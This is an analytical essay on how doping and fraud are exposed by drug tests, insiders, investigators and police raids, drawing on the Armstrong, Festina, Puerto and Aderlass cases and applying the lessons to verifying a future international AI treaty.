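# Insiders, investigators and technical testing in exposing doping and fraud, and what the record implies for AI treaties

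## The ways a hidden violation is found

Doping in sport, accounting fraud and secret weapons programmes are hidden violations, because the people who commit them know the rule and try to hide that they are breaking it. The American cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times from 1999 to 2005, and no drug test in those years led to a sanction against him. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) banned him for life and published a case file of more than 1,000 pages, with sworn testimony from 26 people, including 11 former teammates.

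In several other famous doping and fraud cases, a witness, a reporter or a police search exposed the violator after routine checks had found nothing. But positive tests account for most sanctions in sport, and an ordinary positive test in weightlifting rarely makes the news, so famous cases may overstate the role of human sources. How violations are found matters to governments that want an international agreement on AI, because they would need a way to check that the others keep to it.

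Technical monitoring means using instruments or software to look for a violation without relying on anyone's testimony. Examples include a urine test, an automated check of a company's ledger and a power meter on a data centre. An insider knows about a violation because they took part in it or worked near it. An investigator, such as a police officer or journalist, is not involved in the violation and looks for it by making enquiries.

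### How anti-doping is organised

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded in 1999 as a result of scandals including the Festina affair in cycling the year before, according to Riedl's *A guide to the expected changes to the WADA Code* (2025). WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook in effect since 2004, and checks that sports bodies and national agencies apply it. Those bodies, including USADA, collect the samples, and WADA-accredited laboratories analyse them. A laboratory that finds a banned substance or its traces reports an adverse analytical finding, or positive test. WADA's *2019 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report* separates analytical violations, which rest on such a finding, from non-analytical ones. The non-analytical violations cover nine articles of the Code: use or attempted use, evading or refusing a test, three missed tests or filing failures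 within 12 months, tampering, possession, trafficking, giving a banned drug to an athlete, complicity, and working with people the Code puts off limits.

The testing programme itself can uncover a non-analytical violation without an informant, as it does when an athlete refuses to give a sample or misses three tests. Coaches and doctors give no samples, so they can be caught only through non-analytical cases. Of the 377 non-analytical violations that WADA counted for 2019, 351 involved athletes and 26 involved such support staff.

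### The channels

A scheduled test works only if testers reach the right person at the right time and use a method that can detect the substance. It also depends on the detection window, the period after use when the substance or its traces can still be found. Suppose an athlete takes a single dose in a year and testers call on ten random days. The chance that at least one test falls within the window is about 8% if the window is three days and about 83% if it is 60 days. An athlete who knows the window, or knows when the tester is coming, can lower these odds. A positive test is strong evidence that the athlete had the substance in their body at that time, but it usually provides no evidence of who supplied it.

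The yield also varies with the population tested. In the 2019 figures, 1,339 samples from bodybuilding produced 271 positives, about one in five, while 40,233 samples from football produced 138, about one in 290. These rates do not measure the share of athletes who dope, because testers choose whom to test and athletes time their drug use around the tests.

Automated checks continuously scan records for departures from the normal pattern. Banks use them on transactions. In sport, software compares an athlete's blood values with that athlete's history, in a record called the biological passport, and experts review the outliers. An automated check needs data that the violator cannot easily falsify, and it mostly yields flags rather than proof. If a company runs 100,000 payments through a check that catches 80% of false payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and 50 of the payments are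 false, the check produces about 40 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, all of which someone has to review.

Auditors examine the accounts, stocks or sites that an organisation presents to them. They need access and a fair amount of cooperation. Since they usually check only a sample, they can miss a falsehood outside it. They are good at finding inconsistent figures but much less able to detect an activity that was never recorded, because they can learn very little about an undeclared warehouse from even a perfect count of a declared one.

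A tip from an insider can fill that gap. It requires someone who knows about the violation, has a reason to speak, and can reach a listener without being ruined for it. The tip may reveal details that no instrument records, such as where a second warehouse is, who gave the orders, and whether the conduct was deliberate. Tips can be unreliable, because insiders may be mistaken or malicious and many know only their own part of a scheme. Confessions provide the same kind of detail, often with names, but they tend to come late, when the person already faces evidence and hopes for a lighter penalty.

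Victims notice harm, often before they know its cause. An investor who cannot withdraw her money knows when the withdrawal failed and how much she is missing, and she has a strong motive to complain. Victims' complaints are a poor way to find violations when the harm is spread thinly or looks like bad luck. An honest athlete who finishes fourth behind three dopers is usually in this position.

Police can search homes and seize phones, drugs and ledgers, which sports agencies generally cannot do. But police normally need prior suspicion, and the conduct must be a crime where they operate. Doping itself is not a crime in every country. Journalists cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. They need time, sources who trust them and a publisher prepared to face a libel suit, and their published findings make it awkward for the responsible authority to do nothing. Short sellers borrow shares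 and sell them, hoping the price will fall so they can buy them back for less. The profit pays for months of studying filings and checking whether a company's factories exist, but it also gives short sellers a motive to exaggerate. Short selling works only where there are shares to sell, so it has no counterpart in exposing a state's secret programme.

Anti-doping agencies employ their own investigators, whose work has until now been covered by the standard that governs testing. WADA proposed a dedicated standard in a consultation paper, *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, saying that the anti-doping landscape had evolved and that practitioners wanted one. Its Executive Committee adopted the *2027 International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* in Busan in December 2025, and it binds agencies from 1 January 2027. The change is evidence that the people who run the testing system think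 it needs investigations alongside it, but it does not measure how many violations investigators find.

### From first alert to sanction

Finding a violation takes several steps, and a channel that works well for one may be useless for another. The first alert is the information that first gives an outsider who is willing to act a specific reason to suspect a violation. The definition includes willingness to act because rumours can circulate in a sport or on a trading floor for years among people who have no intention of doing anything about them. The next step is confirmation, in which someone checks whether the alert is genuine and whether it has an innocent explanation. Then comes proof, the evidence on which a tribunal or agency formally establishes the violation. Finally, a body with the authority to impose a penalty must be willing to do so.

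Many alerts do not make it through all these steps, even when they come from a laboratory. In 2019 laboratories analysed 278,047 samples and reported 2,701 positives, about 1%. By the end of January 2021, 1,537 of those had led to a sanction. Another 297 had a valid medical reason, such as an exemption for a prescribed drug. Anti-doping organisations closed 274 more because there was no case to answer, for instance because the athlete had taken the drug by a permitted route or the sample had not been handled according to the standards. Disciplinary proceedings cleared the athlete in 49 cases, and 544 were still pending.

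The same figures suggest how much the last step matters. WADA lists one group of sports separately from those whose organisations have signed the Code. That group had 221 positives but only 57 sanctions, and 140 of its cases ended as "no case to answer", a category that includes cases outside WADA's jurisdiction. The laboratory testing was presumably no worse in these sports, so it is more likely that no body had both the duty and the power to punish many of the positives.

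### Three meanings of "decisive"

Calling a source decisive in a case can mean that it gave the first alert, that it supplied the proof, or that the case would have failed without it. Different sources may fit each meaning. For example, a team employee might tell an agency that a rider takes a short-lived drug late on Sunday evenings. The agency sends a tester at dawn on Monday, the sample is positive, and a panel bans the rider. The employee gave the first alert and the laboratory supplied the proof. The case depended on both, because the tester would have come on the wrong day without the tip, and the panel would have had only one person's word against another's without the laboratory result. WADA's statistics would list the case as an analytical violation and leave out the employee's role.

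The order can also be reversed. Suppose software flags an odd blood profile, the agency questions the rider's teammates, and three of them testify that they saw him dope. Technical monitoring gave the first alert and insiders supplied the proof, but a newspaper would probably focus on the teammates' courage. USADA's proof against Armstrong included payment records, emails and laboratory data as well as testimony, but that list alone doesn't show where the first alert came from.

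The last of the three meanings matters most to anyone designing an enforcement system, since it bears on what would go undetected if a channel were missing. It is also the hardest to establish, because case files seldom show what would have happened otherwise. Two sources can each be indispensable, as in the Monday test, but sometimes neither is, as when two clerks independently report the same false invoice in the same week.

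Much of the confusion about whether people or instruments catch more violators comes from mixing these meanings. WADA sorts doping violations by type of proof, while surveys of workplace fraud usually record how the organisation first learned of the fraud. A high share for tests in doping and a high share for tips in fraud can therefore both be correct, but neither figure alone shows how many cases would have failed without that source.

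### What an AI treaty might limit

A training run, the computation that produces an advanced AI model, can occupy thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and its collaborators, concentrates on uses of that size and leaves smaller activities alone. A treaty might cap the number of operations in a training run, or require developers to test a model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before they deploy it widely. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Persuasion, goes further and calls for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. Under any of these rules, monitors would check that the declared uses of chips were what the owner claimed, and look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden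 data centres. A secret AI project, meaning development that a party hides because the agreement forbids or limits it, could be in either. Baker and colleagues propose using both instruments and human sources for this monitoring, and they note that many of the technologies do not yet exist or lack stress-testing.

No treaty of this kind was in force in late November 2026. The closest is the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on training runs or chips. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

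At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's closing text was a political appeal, not an agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

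The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have done little more than talk to each other. In September they agreed on a hotline for dangerous AI incidents and a regular dialogue. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, their presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Verification has at least entered the diplomacy. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders had endorsed a Norwegian and Finnish call to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". China favours a role for the UN but did not sign the call, and the United States opposes any global governance of AI.

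## How Lance Armstrong passed drug tests and was banned on testimony

For years Lance Armstrong and his representatives answered doping accusations by saying he had never failed a drug test. The main source on how he was caught is USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*, published in October 2012. It is a prosecutor's account, and because Armstrong declined a hearing, no arbitrators heard the witnesses and nobody cross-examined them. The International Cycling Union (UCI), the sport's governing body, later set up an independent commission with access to UCI's own files. The commission's *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015) confirmed some of USADA's account and corrected one important part.

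### How many tests he took

Armstrong's lawyer said on television in 2005 that his client had passed more than 300 tests in a fourteen-year career. Armstrong then stayed retired until late 2008 and raced for just over two more years, by the end of which his lawyers were claiming "500 to 600 tests". USADA had tested him fewer than 60 times, and UCI said it had collected about 215 blood or urine samples from him. Those add up to fewer than 275. Others, such as the French anti-doping agency, also tested him, but they seem unlikely to have done enough tests to make up the difference. Two senior UCI officials had repeated Armstrong's number in interviews, which seems to have helped it spread.

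Even the lower count is probably too high, because it appears to include blood that UCI drew for health checks and for the biological passport. UCI measured values such as red cell concentration in those samples and did not test them for banned drugs. The cycling blog Inrng went through the decision when it was released and read it as showing no more than 200 tests.

### The results that were not clean

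In 1999, when Armstrong won his first Tour de France, his samples from the first two days contained a corticosteroid, an anti-inflammatory drug that riders could use only for a medical reason. Teammates told USADA that he had no authorisation for it. Emma O'Reilly, the team's masseuse, testified that while she was giving him a massage, he and team officials agreed on a cover story in which the team doctor would backdate a prescription for a saddle-sore cream. She understood from Armstrong that the drug had come from an injection a few weeks earlier.

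The commission counted four positive corticosteroid tests at that Tour, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative, and found that Armstrong had written "nil" on the form where riders declared their medicines. UCI's rule at the time, as quoted on verbruggen.ch, the website of then UCI president Hein Verbruggen, required a sanction for an undeclared drug even if the rider produced a medical certificate after the test. UCI accepted the certificate anyway. Marty and colleagues cite this as a clear example of UCI failing to apply its own rules. The laboratory had detected the drug, so the claim that Armstrong never tested positive was true only in the sense that UCI never treated the result as a violation.

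The next finding, published six years later, came from the same race. Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that improves endurance by raising the number of red blood cells. No valid test for the synthetic form existed in 1999. In 2004 the French national laboratory began testing stored urine from the 1999 Tour for it as a research project, without knowing which rider had given which sample. The newspaper L'Équipe then matched six of the samples to Armstrong using his doping control forms, which UCI had released with his consent. It published the results on 23 August 2005 under the headline "The Armstrong Lie".

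The test separates the EPO in a sample into bands and measures what share lies in the region typical of the synthetic drug. The French laboratory treated 85% or more as positive. In its chart, which USADA later obtained, Armstrong's six samples ranged from 88.7% to 100%. But the laboratory had tested them for research and had not followed the disciplinary procedure, which requires it to confirm a positive result on a second portion of the same sample. UCI appointed a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman, to investigate, and he concluded in 2006 that the results could not prove a violation. According to Marty and colleagues, UCI deliberately limited him to procedural questions, and UCI and Armstrong's team took a large part in drafting his report. verbruggen.ch's *The Vrijman report* disputes that his mandate was so narrow. Either way, Vrijman's procedural objection doesn't explain how synthetic EPO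 got into the urine. The laboratory had kept the samples frozen under controlled access and saw no scientific basis for attributing the result to deterioration.

USADA's witnesses got the story of the 2001 Tour de Suisse wrong, or at least passed it on wrongly. Tyler Hamilton and Floyd Landis, both former teammates, said Armstrong had told them separately that he tested positive for EPO at the race and had been able to make the result go away. Landis added that money was involved. USADA treated their accounts as well corroborated, partly because the director of the Lausanne laboratory confirmed that some samples from the race were suspicious and that UCI had told him at least one was Armstrong's.

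Marty and colleagues obtained the Lausanne laboratory's results. Testers took five samples from Armstrong during the race, and the laboratory analysed three of them for EPO. It reported all three as negative but noted "strong suspicion" about two, which had scored 75.1% and 70% when the laboratory required 80% for a positive. It added that it had never obtained such results from people who had not doped. The commission's summary mentions three suspicious samples, but its detailed account lists two, as does Sky Sports' *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report a full breakdown of findings*. The commission concluded that there was no positive test to hide. It found no sign that the $25,000 Armstrong gave UCI in May 2002 was a payment for silence, though it thought UCI was unwise to accept it.

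Hamilton and Landis may well have accurately reported what Armstrong told them, but they had no direct knowledge of the laboratory result. The paperwork is better evidence of that result than their testimony.

The laboratory was cautious because natural variation can also push the score up. A high threshold protects honest athletes but also lets some users through. The Lausanne director indicated to USADA that the 2001 samples would have been positive under the criteria in force by 2012. Even so, a suspicious result could have prompted UCI to test Armstrong harder. Several of the commission's sources said UCI instead told him and his entourage about it. At the following Tour de France, testers took ten samples from him, which Inrng calculated was the minimum required given his stage wins and days in the leader's jersey. A French laboratory informally told UCI of another suspicious result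 of his in June 2002.

The last set of results comes from Armstrong's comeback. USADA asked Christopher Gore, head of physiology at the Australian Institute of Sport, to examine 38 blood samples taken between October 2008 and April 2012. He rejected four for reasons such as slow transport to the laboratory. Seven samples from the 2009 and 2010 Tours had unusually low percentages of reticulocytes, the young red cells that the body makes fewer of after an athlete transfuses his own stored blood. Gore put the chance of this happening naturally at less than one in a million. He also found that the volume of Armstrong's plasma, the liquid part of the blood, fell back to its pre-race level over three days in the middle of the 2009 Tour, although long races normally increase it.

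Inrng found the decision as a whole damning but was wary of the one-in-a-million figure, because courtroom experts have a poor record with probabilities. Gore's figure is an estimate of how often such values would occur in a rider who had not transfused. It depends on his assumptions about normal variation, and it isn't the probability that Armstrong was innocent. USADA also could not check the laboratory data behind UCI's samples, because UCI would not release the data without Armstrong's consent, which he refused.

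### Why the tests missed him

For much of his career Armstrong used drugs and methods that no test could detect. Hamilton testified that he, Armstrong and a third rider took EPO every third or fourth day in the first two weeks of the 1999 Tour. By 2000 the team had heard that an EPO test was coming, and it moved its best climbers to transfusions of their own blood, which laboratories could not detect. A doctor drew half a litre from each rider some weeks before the Tour, and staff put it back during the race. The EPO test arrived in 2000 and came into wide use in 2001, but by then the team could use transfusions instead.

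Riders timed their doses of drugs that laboratories could detect. Michele Ferrari, the Italian doctor who advised Armstrong, understood how the EPO test worked and how long traces lasted. On his advice, riders took small amounts of EPO in the evening, when testers rarely came, and expected to be clean by morning. They handled testosterone in much the same way. The rules allowed cortisone for medical use, so team doctors certified a medical need that did not exist.

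The team also usually knew when testers were coming. Jonathan Vaughters, another teammate, told USADA that riders typically had about an hour's notice at races. This mattered most for UCI's blood checks, which stopped a rider from starting if red cells made up more than half of his blood volume. An infusion of salt water lowers that proportion within about twenty minutes. At the 1998 world championships, while a UCI tester was setting up in the riders' lodgings, the team doctor walked past him with a litre of saline hidden under his raincoat and gave it to Armstrong in a bedroom. In 2009, according to the French anti-doping agency, UCI officials delayed the testing of Armstrong's team at the Tour by at least half an hour. In 2010, WADA's observers saw team lookouts watching a hotel car park from behind a curtain.

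Riders were even less likely to be caught between races. The UCI had no organised out-of-competition testing in 1999, and riders did not have to report where they trained. Armstrong skipped most of the early season that year and trained in the mountains, which kept him away from the testers at races. Riders who had just doped didn't answer the door, and Hamilton recalled that this usually did not count as a missed test.

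Later rules required athletes to file their whereabouts, but the filings were accurate only if the athlete was honest. On 24 March 2010 Armstrong emailed Ferrari's son a calendar with three trips to Aspen and a race in New Mexico. The schedule he filed with USADA six days later omitted all four and placed him at home in Austin. He corrected the entries on the day he travelled or shortly before, in some cases weeks after he had made his plans.

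Marty and colleagues put much of the blame on the UCI, whose policy until about 2006 they describe as containment. It ran a predictable testing programme aimed at protecting riders' health and the sport's image. Officials announced sample collections and then left riders unattended, which gave those with a good doctor time to prepare. Testing failed partly because of the limits of the chemistry and partly because of how the UCI used the tests.

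### What 200 passed tests are worth

Armstrong's defence relied on the intuition that a doper might get lucky a few times but not hundreds of times. The arithmetic behind it is simple. Let p be the chance that one test catches a rider who dopes. He passes that test with chance 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, he passes n of them with chance

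(1 − p)^n

If each test has a 2% chance of catching a doping rider, the rider has about a 1.8% chance of passing 200 tests. If each test has a 0.5% chance, that rises to about 37%. Suppose a rider is initially equally likely to be doping or clean, and clean riders always pass. After 200 passes, the probability that the rider is doping falls from 50% to about 2% in the first case, but only to about 27% in the second. The number of passed tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how likely each test was to detect doping.

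Independence is a bigger problem than the size of p. A method that beats one test will usually beat the next test of the same kind, because the chemistry, the hours and the advance warning haven't changed. Suppose that 96% of dopers have a method the tests cannot detect, and that the careless 4% have an even chance of being caught each time. The first test then catches 2% of dopers, just as in the example above. But the share who pass all n tests is now

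0.96 + 0.04 × (0.5)^n

A doper's chance of passing every test is about 96.1% after five tests and 96% after 200, where the independent model predicted 1.8%. Our observer, who started at even odds, should still put the probability of doping at about 49% after 200 clean results. Nearly all the information came from the first few tests, which caught the careless riders.

These numbers are invented, and the real situation was less extreme. Even a careful rider sometimes makes a mistake or has bad luck with timing, which gives each test a new chance of catching him. George Hincapie, who rode with Armstrong on all seven winning Tour teams, described one such case at a race in Spain in 2000. Armstrong had told him that he had just taken testosterone. When Hincapie heard that testers were at the hotel, he texted Armstrong a warning, and Armstrong dropped out of the race. He would have had no reason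 to leave if a test that day had no chance of catching him.

A new kind of test can add much more than repeating an old one. Repeating the 1999 tests on Armstrong's urine samples from that year would not have revealed EPO, because none of those tests could detect it. A later analysis using a method that could detect EPO found it in six samples.

### From a tip to a ban

The investigation started with Kayle Leogrande, a much less famous cyclist. In November 2008 USADA took him to a hearing for using EPO, without a positive test, and he received a two-year ban. In January 2009 several sources gave the agency information about who might have supplied him and others, and it began looking into doping among cyclists in Southern California. Its staff came to think Landis might know something useful. Before they had contacted him about it, a local man named Paul Scott told the agency's science director,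 Daniel Eichner, that Landis had useful information and that Armstrong's old team had run a doping programme.

Scott met Eichner on 12 April 2010 and described the programme in detail, including the transfusions and the people who ran it. Eight days later Landis himself met Travis Tygart, USADA's chief executive, and talked about his own doping and that of others. On 30 April Landis repeated some of these admissions in an email to the president of USA Cycling. UCI, which received a copy, dismissed the allegations without investigating and sued him for defamation.

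Scott's information was the first alert in the case that ended in the ban, although the investigators who received it were already looking into related matters. There were already public reasons to suspect Armstrong. The journalist David Walsh had reported Armstrong's work with Ferrari in the Sunday Times in July 2001, when Ferrari was about to stand trial in Italy over doping, and L'Équipe had published the EPO results in 2005. Neither story led to a sanction. In 2010, Scott's information reached an agency that had the authority to bring a case and no stake in protecting the sport's biggest star.

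Federal prosecutors in California were also investigating the team, with a grand jury that could compel people to testify. USADA deferred to them and conducted only a handful of interviews from late 2010 onwards. On 3 February 2012 the US Attorney, Andre Birotte, closed the inquiry without charges. USADA asked for evidence that had not gone before the grand jury, but had received none by October. It interviewed most of its witnesses itself between mid-March and mid-June. None of the evidence in its file came from the prosecutors. The federal inquiry may still have helped indirectly, since some of those witnesses had already told their story to federal officials and would have found it harder to go back to denying everything, but this is a guess.

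USADA notified Armstrong of the case on 12 June 2012. He sued to stop it, a federal judge dismissed the suit on 20 August, and three days later he announced that he would not go to arbitration. USADA banned him the next day. When the agency published its evidence, Tygart said in *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart Regarding The U.S. Postal Service* that 15 of the 26 sworn witnesses were riders with knowledge of the team's doping. For the 1999 Tour, five of Armstrong's eight teammates had first-hand evidence against him and admitted breaking the rules themselves that year.

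Documents supported the witnesses where memory alone might not have been enough. Italian police had obtained the records of Ferrari's Swiss company, which showed more than $1 million in payments from Armstrong. In an arbitration over his Tour bonuses, Armstrong had sworn that he'd had no professional relationship with Ferrari since 1 October 2004. Cycling Weekly's *USADA's Armstrong doping report in brief* lists a $100,000 transfer to Ferrari on 29 March 2005. That payment could have been for earlier work, but another teammate, Tom Danielson, also remembered a training meeting with both men that year.

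USADA charged Armstrong only with non-analytical violations: using and possessing banned drugs and methods, trafficking, giving drugs to others, and helping to cover up the violations. It used the laboratory results as corroboration and said that it would have gone ahead without them. Charging him this way also had a legal advantage. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a case based on a sample belongs to the organisation that had the sample collected, which for many of Armstrong's samples was UCI. Other cases belong to the organisation that discovered the violation. UCI claimed the Armstrong case in July 2012, after deferring to USADA for a month, and charges that depended on UCI's samples would have made that claim much stronger. The choice of charges is therefore an imperfect guide to the strength of the laboratory evidence.

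Testimony also let USADA act on older doping. The Code normally bars cases more than eight years old, but USADA argued that Armstrong's lies under oath and pressure on witnesses had suspended that limit, and it disqualified his results from August 1998 onwards. He never contested this before arbitrators.

Armstrong's lawyer, quoted in KBIA's *Doping Agency Says 11 Teammates Testified Against Lance Armstrong*, called the decision a "one-sided hatchet job" built on perjurers, coerced testimony and sweetheart deals. The complaint had some merit. The six witnesses who were still racing accepted six-month bans instead of the usual two years. Landis had tested positive for testosterone at the 2006 Tour and denied doping for years, sometimes under oath. Hamilton had served a ban after a positive test in 2004. If either had been the only witness, a panel would have had good reason to doubt his testimony.

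But the case did not depend on either man alone. Hincapie, whom Armstrong had called "like a brother", gave evidence against him though he still thought highly of him as a cyclist. Four other riders testified that Landis had told them the same story about Armstrong before Landis himself tested positive, so he can't have invented it afterwards out of bitterness. By speaking up, Landis also exposed himself to prosecution over the money he had raised for his defence, and he agreed to repay donors nearly half a million dollars. Armstrong admitted doping in a television interview in January 2013. Two years later, in a statement carried in Keker's *International Cycling Federation Releases Cycling-Independent Commission Report* (2015), he thanked the commission for letting him assist it and said he was "deeply sorry for many things I have done".

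Testing may have contributed to Armstrong's fall, because drug tests had caught two important witnesses, Landis and Hamilton, before they talked. Landis denied doping for more than three years after his positive test, so the test did not make him confess. But it ended his career at the top of the sport, which removed one of his main reasons for keeping quiet.

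## Police raids and seizures in cycling and skiing

USADA's records of Armstrong's payments to Ferrari came from Italian police. A search of a team car or a doctor's refrigerator can also turn up the drug supply, a customer list and bags of stored blood. It can therefore expose everyone who used the same supplier, whereas a urine test covers one athlete. A search can also find evidence after a drug is no longer detectable in an athlete's body. It can reveal transfusions of an athlete's own blood as well, because someone has to draw, label and refrigerate the blood.

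Raids and seizures by customs officers and police exposed doping networks in France in 1998, in Spain in 2006, and in Austria and Germany in 2019. These cases are weak evidence of how often searches succeed, because raids that find nothing rarely become famous. They are more useful for comparing what happened afterwards, which depended heavily on national law.

### The Festina affair

On the morning of 8 July 1998, three days before the Tour de France began in Dublin, customs officers stopped a car on the French side of the Belgian border near Lille. The driver, Willy Voet, was a masseur for Festina, one of the strongest teams in cycling. Two coolers behind his seat held 234 doses of EPO, along with growth hormone and testosterone. Sports Illustrated's *Drug Pedaling* (1999), based on interviews with Voet, reports 24 vials of growth hormone and testosterone combined. *Discours de la 2e secrétaire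 Sofia Bougrine* (2025), a speech at the Paris bar about the later trial, lists 80 doses of growth hormone and 160 of testosterone. The two counts agree if each vial held ten doses.

Accounts differ on whether someone had tipped off customs. Rouleur's *Festina '98* reports that the officers acted on a tip, but gives no source. Hacke (2011), in *From Festina to Team Telekom/Team T-Mobile*, wrote that they were "simply doing their job". Voet's story fits either version. He said he could never explain why he left the motorway at the last exit in Belgium and crossed on a back road, so no informant could have known he would take that route. But an officer was standing in the middle of the road, and four more were waiting in a car hidden in the bushes. They might have been looking for a Festina car, or for any smuggler using back roads.

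Customs also had its own reason to look inside team vehicles. In March, according to the Mail & Guardian, officers at Reims had found 104 doses of EPO in a vehicle belonging to another team, TVM. No informant has been named, so the tip is best treated as a rumour. If the stop was routine, the first alert in cycling's most important doping case came from neither an insider nor a drug test.

The drugs proved only that Voet was carrying them, and he claimed at first that they were for his own use. Then he heard Festina's riders say on a television near his cell that they were clean and the drugs must be his. On 14 July he told investigators that he had been delivering them to the team's nine riders at the Tour. He had also kept coded notebooks recording what each rider took. According to Voet, the team's director, Bruno Roussel, told Voet's wife to destroy the notebooks, but she gave them to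 the authorities.

Police also raided Festina's headquarters near Lyon on the day of the stop, according to The Independent's diary of the race, *Tour De France* (1998). They later announced that they had found a document there describing drug programmes for the riders. A Belgian judge ordered a search of the office of the team doctor, Eric Rijckaert, where police found computer files on the riders' EPO use. Police arrested Roussel and Rijckaert on 15 July. Roussel confessed to an organised programme, and the Tour expelled the team two days after the arrests. Police took all nine riders into custody on 23 July, and five of them admitted doping the next day. The team's star, Richard Virenque, did not admit it until the trial in October 2000.

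Ten people faced charges at that trial, in Lille. The court convicted eight of them, cleared Virenque, and dropped the case against Rijckaert because of his failing health. Nobody convicted went to prison. Roussel received a one-year suspended sentence and Voet a ten-month one. The riders' sporting bans were also short. Three Frenchmen got six months each, and the Swiss federation suspended Virenque for nine months.

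Routine testing had caught almost none of this. Voet estimated that he had treated about 500 riders in 20 years and that all but perhaps twenty had doped. He said only two had ever failed a test before the 1998 Tour. These are one man's recollections, and he had a book to sell, but what happened at the race partly supports them. The ordinary drug tests at the 1998 Tour caught no one, although police had found enough to break up two teams. In 2004, once a test for EPO existed, a laboratory re-tested urine from the race. *Jalabert positif à l'EPO lors du Tour de France 1998*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that a French Senate inquiry later matched the results to riders, including Laurent Jalabert, leader of the Spanish team ONCE. At the trial, Virenque explained his attitude to doping by saying, "As long as the person doesn't test positive, they're not taking drugs," according to the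 introduction to an extract from Voet's *Breaking the Chain*.

The TVM case shows how much depended on the authorities' willingness to act. Officials had the 104 doses in March, but prosecutors in Reims did nothing about them for four months. In July, when the Festina case was all over the news, police raided TVM's hotel, arrested the team's manager and doctor, and returned days later to take hair, blood and urine samples from the riders. A court later gave three team staff suspended sentences.

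The police investigation disrupted the 1998 Tour. The riders staged a sit-down protest and later rode a whole stage at a crawl, and several Spanish teams went home. Of the 189 starters, 96 reached Paris (Whittle, *The 1998 Tour de France*). When the race seemed about to collapse, a guest from the interior ministry told the Tour's director that police would stop going after riders and concentrate on doctors and masseurs. The director passed this on to the riders, who agreed to continue.

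### Operación Puerto

The Spanish case began with an insider. In March 2004 Jesús Manzano, who had ridden for the Kelme team until the previous year, described systematic doping on the team to the newspaper AS. He accused Eufemiano Fuentes, a doctor who had worked for Kelme. His statements led the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, to investigate Fuentes, but officers did not arrest him and four others until 22 May 2006.

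Police found in Fuentes's Madrid clinic and offices EPO, steroids, growth hormone and bags of blood marked with code names. The case archive Doping.nl reports 186 bags of blood, while Reuters' *Spain to hand over blood samples in Operation Puerto case* reports 211 bags of blood and plasma. The bags proved that somebody was preparing for transfusions, which no drug test of the time could have shown.

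Identifying the athletes whose blood was in the bags was harder. A code name can be deciphered, but a sports tribunal will want firmer evidence, and a DNA match requires a second sample from the suspected athlete. In 2007 German prosecutors matched some of the bags to Jan Ullrich, the 1997 Tour winner. Italy's Olympic committee later matched another to the Spanish rider Alejandro Valverde, using blood that testers had taken from him when the 2008 Tour passed through Italy, and he served a two-year ban. That routine sample could not reveal doping by itself, but it linked him to blood seized in a police raid.

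Both matches depended on authorities outside Spain. Doping was not a crime there in 2006, so prosecutors charged Fuentes with endangering public health. Under that charge the athletes were possible victims of his medical practice, and the criminal court had little need to know who they were. By May 2007 officials had cleared fifteen of the athletes implicated, while only three had confessed or faced evidence of blood doping. Being cleared was weak evidence of innocence. Isidro Nozal, a rider Spanish officials had cleared, later said that Fuentes gave him three transfusions before a race in 2005, though he denied that this was doping. A blood check at that race had found his red cell level above the legal limit, and he had missed two weeks of competition as a result.

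In April 2013 a judge gave Fuentes a one-year suspended sentence and ordered the blood bags destroyed, for privacy reasons according to AP. WADA, the UCI, the Spanish cycling federation and the Italian Olympic committee appealed because the bags were the best evidence they were likely to get. In June 2016 a higher court in Madrid gave them access to the bags but acquitted Fuentes, according to Doping.nl. WADA (2016) welcomed the ruling but said it was "dismayed" by the delay.

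The delay may have mattered more than the ruling. By then the eight-year limit on doping cases had run out, according to SBS's *Spain to send Puerto blood samples to WADA*. Researchers thought the bags came from 35 athletes, only a handful of whom had been punished, according to Cycling Weekly's *Judge rules athletes implicated in Operation Puerto can be identified*. The police had found the network within about two years of Manzano's interview, but the authorities who could ban its customers then spent ten years trying to get the evidence.

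### Operation Aderlass

In early 2019 the Austrian cross-country skier Johannes Dürr, who had tested positive for EPO at the 2014 Winter Olympics, described his blood doping on German television. His admissions led investigators to Mark Schmidt, a doctor in Erfurt, Germany. The resulting investigation was named Operation Aderlass, after the German word for bloodletting.

Schmidt had faced a similar accusation in 2009, when the cyclist Bernhard Kohl, whom a drug test had caught the year before, said that Schmidt had overseen doping at their former team, Gerolsteiner. Schmidt denied it, and an Austrian court found in his favour in early 2010, saying it could not establish that he had known of Kohl's doping. Kohl may have been wrong about those years, since the blood doping that Schmidt eventually admitted began in 2012. But the court had to weigh Kohl's word against Schmidt's, whereas in 2019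 investigators used an insider's account as grounds for a search.

Police timed the raids for the Nordic World Ski Championships in Seefeld. On 27 February, Austrian police arrested five skiers there while German police searched Schmidt's offices in Erfurt. Skiers who dope with their own blood have it reinfused shortly before a race, so police who raid during a championship have a good chance of finding the athlete, the helper and the blood in the same building. In Seefeld, they found an Austrian skier, Max Hauke, with the needle still in his arm. In Erfurt, police seized about 40 bags of blood.

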